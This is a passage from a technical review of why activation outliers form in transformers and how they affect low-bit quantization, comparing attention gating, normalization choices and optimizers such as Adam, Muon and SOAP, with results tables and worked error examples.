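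The experiment gives weaker evidence that outliers explain the differences. Ahmadian and colleagues counted outlier dimensions in several ways, including the definition from LLM.int8(), and found no clear correlation with the loss from quantization. Direct measurements of activation error tracked that loss better. In one example block, the error at the attention inputs was 6.9 times as large in the fp16 model as in the bf16 model, and 27.7 times as large in OPT-6B as in their own final 6B model.

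### Attention heads with nothing to add

Attention is split into heads, each of which computes its own update for every token. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (*Quantizable Transformers*, 2023) proposed that outliers form because a head often has no useful update to make but has no direct way to output zero. In BERT-base, they found that more than 97% of the outliers in two late layers occurred at separator tokens, full stops and commas, and that the corresponding heads put almost all their attention on those tokens.

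Their explanation has four steps:

1. To add almost nothing, a head puts nearly all its attention on tokens whose own contributions to the update are close to zero. Separators and punctuation, which carry little information, serve as these attention sinks.
2. The softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights, never outputs an exact zero. In a text of 128 tokens, giving one token 99.9% of the attention requires its score to exceed the others by about 11.8. Each further tenfold cut in the remainder adds 2.3 to the gap.
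3. The scores depend on activations that the network has just normalized to a standard size. To get a large score through the normalization, the previous feed-forward block has to output a value that dwarfs the rest of the token's vector.
4. Because the attention weights on the other tokens never reach zero, training always has a small incentive to widen the gap, so the outliers keep growing.

If this is right, a head that can output exact zeros should not produce outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tested two changes. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off the ends:

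clipped softmax = clip((ζ − γ) × softmax + γ, 0, 1).

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, every attention weight below 2.9% becomes exactly zero and stops contributing to the gradient. Gated attention instead multiplies each head's update for each token by a learned number between 0 and 1.

Varying γ tests the mechanism. With γ = −0.003, the largest activation in BERT-base was 688, and perplexity after 8-bit quantization was 636. With γ = −0.03, the largest activation was 20 and perplexity was 4.55. Clipping only the upper end, which allows exact ones but not exact zeros, did not remove the outliers.

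The next table compares the two changes with ordinary attention. ViT is an image classifier, so its scores are accuracies in per cent. The kurtosis values are for the attention outputs, averaged over layers.

| Model | Attention | Before quantization | Largest activation | Kurtosis | Weights and activations at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Ordinary | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
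| | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 | 4.52 |
| | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 201 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M | Ordinary | 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 | 21.18 |
| | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 19,728 | 37.20 |
| | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 16.02 |
| ViT-S/16 | Ordinary | 80.75 | 359 | 1,018 | 69.24 |
| | Clipped softmax | 80.89 | 73.7 | 22.9 | 79.77 |
| | Gated | 81.01 | 79.8 | 19.9 | 79.82 |

Gated attention worked in all three models, and clipped softmax worked in two. In OPT-125M, clipped softmax cut the largest activation to less than a fifth of its previous value, but kurtosis rose elevenfold and the quantized model performed worse. Bondarenko and colleagues have no explanation for this. The largest activation and kurtosis can therefore move in opposite directions, and in this case kurtosis was the better indicator of the quantized model's performance.

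Gating also helped less in larger models. In OPT-1.3B, it lowered 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 29.95, still 145% above the unquantized gated model's 12.21.

### Normalization and Adam

He and colleagues looked for the origin of outliers in two standard ingredients of training, normalization layers and the Adam optimizer.

#### Normalization without learned factors

The learned factor that normalization applies to each hidden dimension can amplify outliers but is not necessary for them. Earlier work and the later study by Raman and colleagues blamed these factors. But when He and colleagues removed them and only rescaled each token's vector to a fixed length, outliers still formed, and this version had the highest kurtosis of all the variants they compared. OPT-6B is further evidence, since Ahmadian and colleagues found that all of its factors equal exactly 1.

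He and colleagues then built a transformer block without the usual normalization layers. To keep training stable, the block scales down its update and normalizes only the vectors that determine the attention scores. A 1.2-billion-parameter model built from these blocks matched the standard model's perplexity of 13.9, with kurtosis up to four orders of magnitude lower.

They connect outliers to how similar the tokens' vectors become inside the network. For n tokens and d dimensions, with activations scaled so that their average square is 1,

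n²d × kurtosis + Σ (products of different dimensions)² = Σ (products of token pairs)².

Each product on the left is an inner product of two columns of the activation matrix, and each product on the right is an inner product of two rows. If all the tokens' vectors have equal length and are unrelated, the right side is nd². If all the vectors are identical, it is n²d², so kurtosis, the correlations between dimensions, or both must be larger. The identity doesn't determine which one grows, but in a 1.2B model with standard normalization, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in the same layer where the average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8.

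#### Why per-coordinate scaling favours single dimensions

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and of its square, v, and changes the weight by

−learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.001. Plain gradient descent would move the first weight a thousand times as far as the second. Adam moves both by about the same amount.

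This makes Adam's step depend on the choice of axes. For example, the gradient (1, 0.001) points almost along the first axis, but Adam's step points diagonally between the two axes. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient has two nearly equal components, and Adam's step points along the original first axis. Adam therefore treats individual hidden dimensions differently from mixtures of them, which gives training a way to concentrate large values in a few dimensions.

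He and colleagues tested this with SOAP, an optimizer that rotates the weights into axes derived from the gradients, applies Adam's scaling there and rotates back. Kurtosis fell sharply, even in models with standard normalization. The same happened when they rotated the axes of AdaFactor, another optimizer with per-coordinate scaling. Lowering the learning rate also reduced outliers, as did raising ε, which weakens the scaling for weights with small gradients. They conclude that extreme outliers probably come from combining normalization with per-coordinate scaling.

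#### Kurtosis beside 8-bit perplexity

They then trained 15 versions of OPT-125M and quantized weights and activations to 8 bits. Each cell below gives the kurtosis, followed by perplexity before and after quantization. Their kurtosis measure has a minimum of 1 and is not comparable with the values in the previous table. The second to fourth rows add changes cumulatively, and the last replaces Adam with SOAP and restores the original ε.

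| Training | Standard block | Gated attention | No normalization layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 25.6: 16.00 → 63.4 | 4.5: 15.63 → 16.2 | 3.6: 15.64 → 16.01 |
| Dropout removed | 46.7: 15.53 → 105.9 | 28.8: 15.08 → 18.7 | 7.1: 15.15 → 15.78 |
| Larger learning rate | 61.4: 15.40 → 59.0 | 28.8: 14.99 → 17.04 | 12.0: 14.96 → 15.60 |
| Larger ε | 43.6: 15.19 → 216.2 | 16.0: 14.78 → 15.54 | 6.0: 14.89 → 15.62 |
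| SOAP | 5.1: 14.80 → 16.43 | 16.7: 14.65 → 15.64 | 1.2: 14.71 → 14.87 |

The best model combines SOAP with the block that has no normalization layers, and quantization raises its perplexity by only 0.16. In the standard block, changing the optimizer to SOAP lowered kurtosis from 43.6 to 5.1, and quantization then caused a modest loss instead of a collapse. This is strong evidence that the outliers caused the collapse, because the architecture and data stayed the same and the unquantized model improved.

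Kurtosis is much better at predicting which models fail than how badly they fail. The standard block had a kurtosis of 25.6 and a perplexity of 63.4 after quantization, while two gated models with a kurtosis of 28.8 stayed below 19. Among the four failing models, the one with the highest kurtosis had the lowest perplexity, though the results varied so much between calibration samples that this order means little. Gating did not reliably prevent outliers, since kurtosis rose from 4.5 to 28.8 when dropout was removed.

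At 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with the standard block and stayed below 10 without normalization layers. Training loss was the same in both cases. A larger ε also kept kurtosis below 10 in the standard block, but training converged much more slowly.

### How trained weights produce a massive activation

Idle attention heads may explain why training favours large values, and research since late 2025 has described how the trained weights produce them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), like the study by Raman and colleagues, traces massive activations to a single layer, and links them to that layer's normalization and weights. After this layer, the activations point in nearly the same direction for every input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama and Qwen models normalization then turns the tokens with massive activations into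 sparse, nearly constant vectors, much as Chen, Lee and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces massive activations to one dimension of the token's vector at the input to the feed-forward block. They appear once the value in that dimension passes a threshold. The paper also finds that an explanation published earlier in 2026 depends on a condition that holds in only a few models, so the details remain in dispute.

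Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, worked through the arithmetic in an image classifier. Leaving out the nonlinear function in the middle, a feed-forward block multiplies its input x by an up-projection A and then a down-projection B. If w is the row of B that produces one output, singular value decomposition, which splits A into separate directions uᵢ and vᵢ with strengths sᵢ, gives

output = Σ sᵢ (w · uᵢ)(vᵢ · x).

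A term becomes very large when w aligns with uᵢ and the input aligns with vᵢ. In the first layer with an extreme outlier, the leading term was 18.189 × (−9.1847) × (−5.6165) = 938. Including the nonlinear function gave an estimate of 884, and the actual activation was 880.

Liang and colleagues also fed random noise into a trained Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and activations above 1,000 still appeared. Real text fed into an untrained copy produced none above 10. They conclude that the trained weights produce outliers mechanically, regardless of the data. The experiment shows that a trained model needs no special input to produce outliers, but it can't show why training led to such weights. Idle attention heads could still be the reason.

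### Penalizing large activations

Liang and colleagues' remedy is a penalty added to the training loss:

penalty = 0.01 × average over blocks of (|activation| / 3)⁴.

An activation of 3 contributes 1 to the average and an activation of 30 contributes 10,000. Like the kurtosis penalty of Shkolnik and colleagues, this penalty uses a fourth power, but it depends on the absolute size of the activations and doesn't target a particular distribution.

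They trained GPT-2 models with and without the penalty and quantized weights and activations to 8 bits:

| Parameters | Penalty | Perplexity at 16 bits | One step per tensor | One step per token and weight channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | No | 20.04 | 86.60 | 21.49 |
| | Yes | 18.83 | 20.82 | 19.00 |
| 350M | No | 16.77 | 1,491 | 19.95 |
| | Yes | 15.18 | 16.50 | 15.40 |
| 1.5B | No | 13.84 | 1,873 | 23.35 |
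| | Yes | 12.39 | 13.09 | 12.63 |

Quantizing with one step size per tensor raised the perplexity of the 1.5B model by 6% when it was trained with the penalty, but made the model trained without it useless. Perplexity at 16 bits was also lower with the penalty, but that comparison is not entirely fair because the unpenalized 350M model collapsed during training and the table uses its best earlier checkpoint.

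The penalty also matters during training. A common 8-bit floating-point format cannot represent magnitudes above 448, so a single activation of 1,000 overflows. Without the penalty, training in 8-bit floating point failed at every size from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. With it, the 1.5B model reached a perplexity of 12.58, close to the 12.39 from 16-bit training, and trained 36% faster.

Liang and colleagues leave 4-bit training to future work. Removing extreme activations did not always preserve accuracy below 8 bits. At 6 bits, the accuracy of the image classifier ViT-B fell from 81.2% to 66.4% with the penalty, compared with 7.4% without it. Swin-T, a smaller classifier, fell from 81.4% to 51.7%, although its largest activation was only 15.

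### Outlier-safe pre-training

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined several of these ideas in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. Their recipe makes three changes:

- Muon replaces Adam for most weights. It decomposes the gradient matrix into UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each direction, and uses UVᵀ as the update. All directions get equal strength, and no hidden dimension gets its own scaling. Whether Muon by itself makes models easier to quantize is disputed.
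- The normalization layers use one learned factor for the whole vector instead of one per dimension.
- A learned matrix after the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, mixes the hidden dimensions, and another before the output layer does the same. Park and colleagues kept Adam for the embeddings because Muon would have slowed training by a further 6%, and the two matrices spread out any outliers that Adam creates there. After training, developers can multiply them into the neighbouring weights.

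The recipe slowed training by about 2% and used a third less memory than standard training. SOAP is estimated to need almost three times as much memory as Adam.

#### What each change contributed

To separate the effects of the three changes, they trained six models on 100 billion tokens each. The scores below are averages over ten benchmarks, with weights, activations and KV cache all at 4 bits. The last column shows the scores with a Hadamard rotation added inside the feed-forward blocks.

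| Training | Excess kurtosis | Score at 16 bits | Score at 4 bits | Score at 4 bits with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| Muon for all weights | 361.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 | 33.1 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 | 38.4 |
| Same, with single-factor normalization | 66.69 | 41.8 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| Same, with embedding matrices instead | 703.23 | 40.0 | 30.4 | 36.2 |
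| All three changes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 38.9 |

Single-factor normalization contributed most, raising the 4-bit score by 7.4 points when added to Muon. The embedding matrices added 1.4 points without this normalization and 1.1 points with it. They had a larger effect on perplexity, lowering it from 44.2 to 19.6 when added last. Replacing Adam with Muon outside the embeddings raised the 4-bit score by 2.2 points.

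None of the six models combines Adam with the other two changes, so the experiment cannot show whether Muon is necessary. The Adam model was trained at a learning rate of 0.005, five times He and colleagues' large setting, and they found that larger learning rates produce more outliers. It may therefore have had more extreme outliers than a typical Adam model. The learning rate also affects how sensitive the loss is to rounding.

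Kurtosis does not closely predict the scores. Using Muon for all weights gave a much lower kurtosis than keeping Adam for the embeddings, but also a lower 4-bit score. With rotation, the model with a kurtosis of 1,575 scored 38.4, almost as high as the one with 0.04. Rotation did not improve the Adam model's score, even though its kurtosis was only slightly higher than 1,575. Muon had evidently changed something that barely affects the average kurtosis, perhaps where in the network the outliers occur.

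#### The trillion-token model

In the trillion-token runs, the outlier-safe model, trained with all three changes, scored 35.7 at 4 bits. The Adam model scored 26.5, which is close to guessing on most of the benchmarks, and twelve open models of similar size scored between 26.2 and 29.3. Calibrated methods narrow the gap considerably. Under plain rounding to 4 bits, perplexity was 45.92 for the outlier-safe model and 14,476 for the Adam model. With SpinQuant, it was 13.66 and 14.94.

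Park and colleagues found no massive activations in the outlier-safe model, but it still had attention sinks. Its attention scores stayed balanced, whereas most scores in the Adam model were strongly negative. Heads can therefore be idle without creating outliers, which weakens the four-step account of Bondarenko and colleagues. Idle heads may create the incentive for large values, while normalization and Adam determine whether training produces a few enormous values or many moderate ones.

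At 16 bits, the outlier-safe model averaged 44.4 and the Adam model 45.9. The outlier-safe model scored lower on nine of the ten benchmarks, with the largest gap on grade-school math problems, where it scored 10.5 against 14.5. After 100 billion tokens, the two recipes had been nearly equal. The 1.5-point loss at 16 bits is small compared with the 9.2 points gained at 4 bits, but it matters to a developer who also serves the model at 16 bits or who would apply SpinQuant anyway.

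Longer training also increased the damage from rounding. The model trained with the outlier-safe recipe lost 3.9 points at 4 bits after training on 100 billion tokens and 8.7 points after a trillion. The longer-trained model was 3 points better at 16 bits but 1.8 points worse at 4 bits, even though its kurtosis stayed low throughout training.

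## Models with milder outliers that quantize worse

In Park and colleagues' longer training run, kurtosis stayed low while the damage from 4-bit rounding grew. Vlassis and colleagues found a larger mismatch between outliers and accuracy loss when they trained the same models with six different optimizers. Muon produced the mildest outliers, yet its larger models were among those that lost the most accuracy at 4 bits. The larger models trained with Shampoo usually lost the least, even though Shampoo produced the most extreme outliers.

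### Six optimizers at equal loss

The experiment covered models of six sizes, from 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all with the architecture of OLMo2, an open language model. The optimizers included AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step), Muon, SOAP, and Scion, which limits each update in much the same way as Muon. They also included Shampoo and PSGD, which multiply each gradient matrix on both sides by matrices estimated from earlier gradients. Up to 760 million parameters, the researchers tried eight learning rates for each combination of optimizer and size. At 1.5 billion, they trained models only with AdamW, Muon and Shampoo.

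A better optimizer reaches a lower loss, which would confound a comparison of the quantized models. For each model size, Vlassis and colleagues therefore compared checkpoints at the lowest validation loss that every optimizer could reach. They rounded the weights and inputs of all linear layers to 4 bits using absmax quantization, with one step size per row and no calibration. The scores below are average accuracies on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and basic science, on which random guessing would score about 33%.

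| Parameters | Shampoo | AdamW | Muon | Scion | PSGD | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 40.84 | 40.23 | 41.88 | 42.44 | 42.69 | 43.36 |
| 125M | 45.68 | 45.15 | 45.23 | 46.04 | 47.39 | 46.35 |
| 350M | 53.93 | 49.23 | 47.42 | 49.80 | 50.09 | 49.08 |
| 500M | 55.65 | 55.17 | 50.60 | 52.14 | 54.01 | 50.91 |
| 760M | 59.26 | 59.22 | 50.00 | 53.74 | 52.11 | 46.22 |
| 1.5B | 63.88 | 62.51 | 47.75 | – | – | – |

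The models had the same loss before quantization, so their scores afterwards indicate how much quantization degraded each one. At 16 bits, the best 1.5B models scored 67.93 with AdamW, 68.16 with Shampoo and 69.19 with Muon. Quantization took Muon from about one point ahead to 15 to 16 points behind. The test loss at this size rose from 2.57 for all three to 3.64 with Shampoo, 3.77 with AdamW and 9.73 with Muon.

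Quantization damaged Muon models more as they grew. Between 350M and 1.5B, the quantized AdamW models improved by 13 points, while the quantized Muon models hardly improved. SOAP did even worse than Muon at 760M. In He and colleagues' 8-bit experiments, SOAP had lowered kurtosis and prevented a collapse, so an optimizer that helps a small model at 8 bits can still produce a larger model that performs poorly at 4 bits.

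In the 760M models, neither the max-to-median ratio (MMR) nor kurtosis, both measured at the output of the last transformer block, correlated with accuracy after quantization. Raising the learning rate increased the MMR with every optimizer, in line with the earlier finding that larger learning rates produce more outliers.

### Splitting the error into inherited and new parts

To explain the mismatch, the researchers followed the rounding error through the network module by module. A module can be a matrix multiplication, a normalization layer or an activation function. If h is the module's output in the original model and h′ its output in the quantized model, the relative error is

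R = ‖h′ − h‖² / ‖h‖²,

the squared length of the difference divided by the squared length of the original output.

The difference has two causes. The module receives an input that already contains errors, and rounding has changed the module itself. One can work out how much each contributes by changing the input first and then the module, or the other way round, and the two orders give slightly different answers. Vlassis and colleagues average them. If a is the part that comes from the input and b the part that comes from the module, then h′ − h = a + b, and

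R = A + B + C, where A = ‖a‖² / ‖h‖², B = ‖b‖² / ‖h‖² and C = 2(a · b) / ‖h‖².

A is the inherited error, B is the new error, and C is their interaction. C is positive when the two errors point in similar directions and negative when they partly cancel.

For a linear layer with weights W and rounding errors E in those weights,

a = (W + E/2) × (error in the input),
b = E × (average of the original and altered inputs) + activation rounding error.

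The gain of a module is its inherited error divided by the total error of the module before it. A gain above 1 means the module amplifies the relative error it receives.

#### A two-layer example

Suppose the input is (1, 1). Layer 1 multiplies the two numbers by 1 and 2, which gives (1, 2). Layer 2 multiplies them by 2 and 0.5, which gives (2, 1). Both outputs have a squared length of 5. For simplicity, only the weights have rounding errors.

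Rounding changes the weight 0.5 in layer 2 to 0.6. In layer 1, it changes either the weight 1 to 1.2 or the weight 2 to 2.2. The error after layer 1 has the same size in both cases but lies in a different dimension.

| | Layer 1 error in dimension 1 | Layer 1 error in dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of layer 1 | (1.2, 2) | (1, 2.2) |
| Total error after layer 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Output of layer 2 | (2.4, 1.2) | (2, 1.32) |
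| Inherited error A | 0.032 | 0.00242 |
| New error B | 0.008 | 0.00882 |
| Interaction C | 0 | 0.00924 |
| Total error after layer 2 | 0.040 | 0.02048 |
| Gain of layer 2 | 4 | 0.30 |

Layer 2 doubles the values in dimension 1 and roughly halves those in dimension 2. The original activations keep the same length, so an error in dimension 1 becomes four times as large relative to them, while an error in dimension 2 shrinks. The new error is almost the same in both cases, and neither case has outlier weights or activations.

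For a linear layer, the gain is the product of two ratios:

gain = (‖W + E/2‖ / ‖W‖)² × (cos φ / cos ψ)².

Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The cosines are the fractions of that maximum by which the layer stretches the incoming error (cos φ) and the original input (cos ψ). In the example, the maximum is 2 with or without rounding, so the first ratio is 1. The layer stretches the original input by a factor of 1, half the maximum, so cos ψ is 0.5. It stretches an error in dimension 1 by a factor of 2, so cos φ is 1 and the gain is (1 / 0.5)² = 4. For an error in dimension 2, cos φ is 0.275 and the gain is 0.30.

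### Why inherited error dominates

In the 760M models, inherited error made up most of the total at nearly every module, whichever optimizer had trained them. This is what one would expect in a deep network. Each module adds its new error once, but the inherited error contains the errors of all the modules before it. Ignoring the interaction term,

total error = gain × previous total error + new error.

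Suppose each of 100 modules adds a new error of 0.01. The total error at the end is 1.0 if the gain is exactly 1, 0.43 if it is 0.98, and 3.1 if it is 1.02, so a 4% difference in the gain changes the final error sevenfold. With a gain of 1, an outlier that made the last module's new error ten times as large would raise the total only from 1.0 to 1.09.

The measured gains fit this account. Linear layers had the highest gain in the Muon model and the lowest in the AdamW and Shampoo models. The spectral norms hardly changed under rounding, so the difference came almost entirely from how closely the incoming errors aligned with the directions that the weights stretch most. This alignment was weaker in the AdamW model and, to a lesser extent, in the Shampoo model. Vlassis and colleagues offer Muon's high gain only as a possible explanation for its losses.

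It is not established why Muon should lead to a high gain. One conjecture that would fit the results is that Muon, which gives all directions of an update equal strength, also evens out the strengths within the trained weight matrices. A matrix that stretches every direction equally has a gain of exactly 1, while a matrix whose strongest directions match the original activations has a gain below 1 because it stretches them more than it stretches random errors.

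Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report a similar accumulation of error in *Bit-by-Bit*. While developing a method for training models at 2 bits, they found much larger errors in later transformer blocks than in earlier ones. Their method therefore splits more outlier channels in the later blocks, replacing each channel with two half-weight copies that together are equivalent to it.

Outliers can still matter when inherited error dominates, because inherited error consists of new errors from earlier modules, which outliers may have enlarged. If outliers doubled the step size everywhere, every new error would quadruple, and so would the total error if the gains stayed the same. But the decomposition shows why an outlier measure from a single layer can be a poor guide to the whole model.

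### Limits of the comparison

Measuring MMR at the last block's output is a serious limitation, because the value there is a poor guide to the grids used in earlier layers. Raman and colleagues found that massive activations arise near the start of the network and that the last layers nearly cancel them, so a measurement after the last block can miss them. The experiment therefore shows only that MMR at this point fails to predict accuracy. The average or maximum MMR over all the quantized inputs might predict it better.

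The total error at the output correlated strongly with the accuracy of the quantized 760M models. This is not surprising, because the error directly measures how far quantization has moved the final activations. It helps to diagnose where a model goes wrong, but calculating it requires running the quantized model beside the original, so it can't replace a measure that predicts the damage from the original model alone.

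Vlassis and colleagues tested only one rounding scheme for finished models, row-wise absmax quantization without clipping. This scheme is especially vulnerable to outliers, since up to several thousand numbers in a row of the 1.5B model share a step. If the MMR were a good predictor anywhere, one would expect it to be one here. They leave other schemes and bit widths to future work, so it remains unclear whether Muon would also do badly with small groups, calibration or 8-bit grids.

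Shampoo's advantage is also less consistent than Muon's disadvantage. At 50M and 125M, Shampoo ranked fifth and fourth among the six optimizers. At 500M it had the best accuracy after quantization but also the highest test loss, 5.22 compared with 3.73 for AdamW. Its accuracy lead over AdamW was 4.7 points at 350M but less than 1.5 points at the three larger sizes. Training the 1.5B model with Shampoo also took 27% longer per step than with AdamW and used 91 GB of memory instead of 66 GB.

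Part of Muon's deficit could come from comparing checkpoints at equal loss. Muon usually reached a lower loss than the other optimizers, so its checkpoint at the common loss presumably came from earlier in training, perhaps while the learning rate was still higher. The learning rate affects how sensitive the loss is to rounding.

### The dispute over Muon

Outlier-safe pre-training, which uses Muon, produced a model that did much better at 4 bits than one trained with Adam. But the recipe also changes the normalization layers and adds matrices next to the embeddings, and Xu (2026) notes in *Survey of Optimizers* that Muon's contribution has to be separated from these architectural changes. Park and colleagues' own comparison of the three changes partly does this. Muon by itself changed the 4-bit score by at most 2.2 points, much less than single-factor normalization did.

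Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) advise readers not to rely on their result in *Advancing Model Refinement*, which seemed to show that Muon helps quantization without any change to the architecture. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Adam and with Muon, quantized the results to 4 bits with GPTQ, and reported that the Muon models lost less accuracy on six of eight benchmarks. They later explained in a correction notice that the training software had replaced the chosen optimizer with AdamW in both groups, so the study did not compare Muon with Adam.

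The corrected study is still useful as a measure of noise. If the outcome on each benchmark were a coin toss, a given group would lose less on at least six of the eight about one time in seven. Activation kurtosis was lower in the supposed Muon group on four of the eight tasks, by up to 2.6 out of about 150. According to the notice, repeated quantizations of the same model can differ by several points on these benchmarks. Small differences between optimizers in single runs therefore mean little, but noise of this size is too small to explain Muon's 15-point deficit in the 1.5B models.

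Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, found that quantization raised perplexity by almost the same percentage with Muon as with AdamW. They continued training the small released models GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M on educational web text, then quantized only the weights to 4 bits with AWQ. Perplexity rose by 3.98% with Muon and 3.55% with AdamW in GPT-2 small, and by 10.96% and 11.12% in Pythia-70M. The gap is larger than the variation between runs only in GPT-2 small. After quantization, the Muon models still had slightly lower perplexity because they had started lower.

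The three experiments differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

| | Vlassis and colleagues | Park and colleagues, Muon outside the embeddings | Geetika and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5B | 1.4B | 124M and 70M |
| Training | From scratch, 30 billion tokens | From scratch, 100 billion tokens | Released models, about 0.4 billion further tokens |
| 4-bit parts | Weights and activations | Weights, activations and KV cache | Weights only |
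| Adam or AdamW | 62.51 | 26.8 | +3.55%, +11.12% |
| Muon | 47.75 | 29.0 | +3.98%, +10.96% |

(The first two columns show accuracy after quantization, where higher is better, and the last shows the rise in perplexity, where lower is better.)

One likely reason for the disagreement is that the Adam baselines differed in quality. Park and colleagues trained their Adam model at a high learning rate, and it scored close to chance at 4 bits, which left little room for Muon to do worse. Vlassis and colleagues chose the best of several learning rates for each optimizer, and their AdamW models tolerated 4-bit quantization reasonably well. Their architecture, OLMo2, may also have helped because it normalizes the vectors that determine the attention scores, which removes one of the causes that Bondarenko and colleagues gave for the growth of outliers.

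If this is right, Muon has two opposing effects. It reduces outliers, which helps greatly when they would otherwise ruin the model. It may also increase the gain, which hurts when the outliers would have been manageable anyway. The small Muon effect in Geetika and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, because they trained an existing model only briefly, which changes it only slightly, and rounded only the weights, which leaves the activations at full precision.

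How activations are treated before rounding may also matter. A Hadamard rotation greatly improved the 4-bit score of Park and colleagues' partly Muon-trained model, whereas Vlassis and colleagues quantized their finished models without one. In a separate experiment, they trained models with simulated 4-bit rounding, using a method that includes a Hadamard transform and clips the values to minimise squared error. The 1.5B model then scored 67.08 with Muon, 66.82 with AdamW and 67.34 with Shampoo. Compared with training at 16 bits, Muon lost 2.1 points, AdamW 1.1 and Shampoo 0.8.

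Muon's large deficit disappears in this experiment, though it still loses the most. The cause could be the transform, the clipping or the chance to adapt during training. Applying a rotation to the finished Muon models and rounding them again would help distinguish these explanations.

### Inputs that break low-bit models

Comparing different texts within one model avoids the differences in optimizer, architecture and training that complicate the Muon dispute. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* They quantized the weights of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits, using several methods, and measured how much the loss rose on each of 10,000 web documents cut to 512 tokens.

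Different quantization methods made their largest errors on mostly the same documents. The errors of two methods on the same model had an average correlation of 0.82. Of the documents in either method's worst 10%, about half were in both lists, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The error therefore depends strongly on how the original model processes a document, and only partly on the details of rounding.

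The worst-affected documents covered a wide range of topics and weren't especially unusual. With 3-bit AWQ, average loss rose by only 0.14 on documents that the original Llama3-70B already predicted poorly (a loss of at least 4), but by 0.67 on those it predicted very well (a loss of at most 1). In a separate test of factual knowledge with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, accuracy fell more on questions about moderately popular subjects than on those about the most obscure ones.

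#### Fewer outliers and larger errors

The documents that quantization harmed most had milder outliers, as measured by kurtosis in the upper layers of the original model, than documents it affected little. They also had smaller activations in the residual stream. In the last layer, the average correlation between activation size and 3-bit error ranged from −0.66 to −0.80 across models.

Chang and colleagues traced this to the normalization before each feed-forward block, which divides a token's vector by its root-mean-square value and then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. One large outlier raises the root-mean-square value, so the division shrinks all the other dimensions. In the last few layers, the dimensions with the largest outliers also tend to have the smallest learned factors.

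Suppose two tokens have the vectors (20, 1, 1, 1) and (5, 1, 1, 1), and the learned factors are 0.1 for the first dimension and 1 for the others. Normalization divides each vector by its root-mean-square value, 10.0 for the first and 2.6 for the second, and multiplies by the learned factors, which gives (0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and (0.19, 0.38, 0.38, 0.38). The second vector was about a quarter as long as the first before normalization, but it is 2.6 times as long afterwards.

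The longer vector increases the effect of rounding errors in the weights, because each error is multiplied by an activation. Xu, Gu and colleagues show that the error in one output of a linear layer is at most half the quantization step of the weights times the sum of the absolute inputs. In the example, this limit is 2.7 times as high for the second token. Chang and colleagues found that larger inputs went with larger output errors in the feed-forward blocks, with correlations above 0.6 in most of the upper layers.

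This is compatible with the evidence from LLM.int8(). Chang and colleagues left the activations at 16 bits, so activation outliers could not make any quantization step coarser. If the activations were quantized, the same outliers would also make their step coarser, and the effect could reverse. Activation outliers can therefore accompany either smaller or larger errors, depending on what is quantized.

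#### Repairing weights and repairing activations

Chang and colleagues then tried to find out where the errors arise. With 3-bit AWQ, the Mistral model's perplexity on its worst-affected documents rose from 5.60 to 8.67. Keeping the weights of the last seven layers (18% of all layers) at 16 bits lowered it only to 8.05, even though the quantized model begins to diverge visibly from the original around the first of these layers. The activations entering these layers already carry errors from earlier layers, as expected from the decomposition of Vlassis and colleagues.

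Replacing the activations was much more effective. The researchers ran each document through the original model, saved the outputs of one component in the upper half of the layers, and inserted them into the quantized model. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B, again on its worst-affected documents.

| Outputs copied from the 16-bit model | Perplexity with 3-bit AWQ |
|---|---|
| None | 10.68 |
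| Up projections | 9.97 |
| Attention | 9.27 |
| Gate projections | 6.42 |
| Whole feed-forward blocks | 5.95 |
| 16-bit model for comparison | 5.62 |

Copying the output of whole feed-forward blocks replaces much of the computation, so the near-complete recovery is not surprising. Copying only the gate projections' output was more informative, as it recovered most of the loss. The gate's output multiplies the up projection's output element by element, which controls how much of it passes on. Copying only the up projections' output recovered little, and made perplexity worse in the Mistral model.

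The errors in the gates came mainly from their inputs. Llama3-8B had a perplexity of 11.02 on these documents when quantized with a different 3-bit method, whose grid points follow a normal distribution. Restoring the gate weights to 16 bits lowered the perplexity to 10.45, but giving the 3-bit gates the original model's inputs lowered it to 6.53. Keeping a few sensitive weight matrices at higher precision is therefore of limited use if errors have already built up before those matrices.

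## Learning-rate decay and how sensitive the loss is to rounding

Quantization step sizes and inherited errors determine how far rounding moves a model from its original state. The resulting increase in loss also depends on how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights. Training can change this steepness without changing the step sizes or the tails of the weights, most clearly when the learning rate falls near the end of a run.

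### From rounding errors to a rise in loss

Suppose rounding changes each weight i by a small error eᵢ. Expanding the loss around the trained weights gives

rise in loss ≈ Σ gᵢeᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ,

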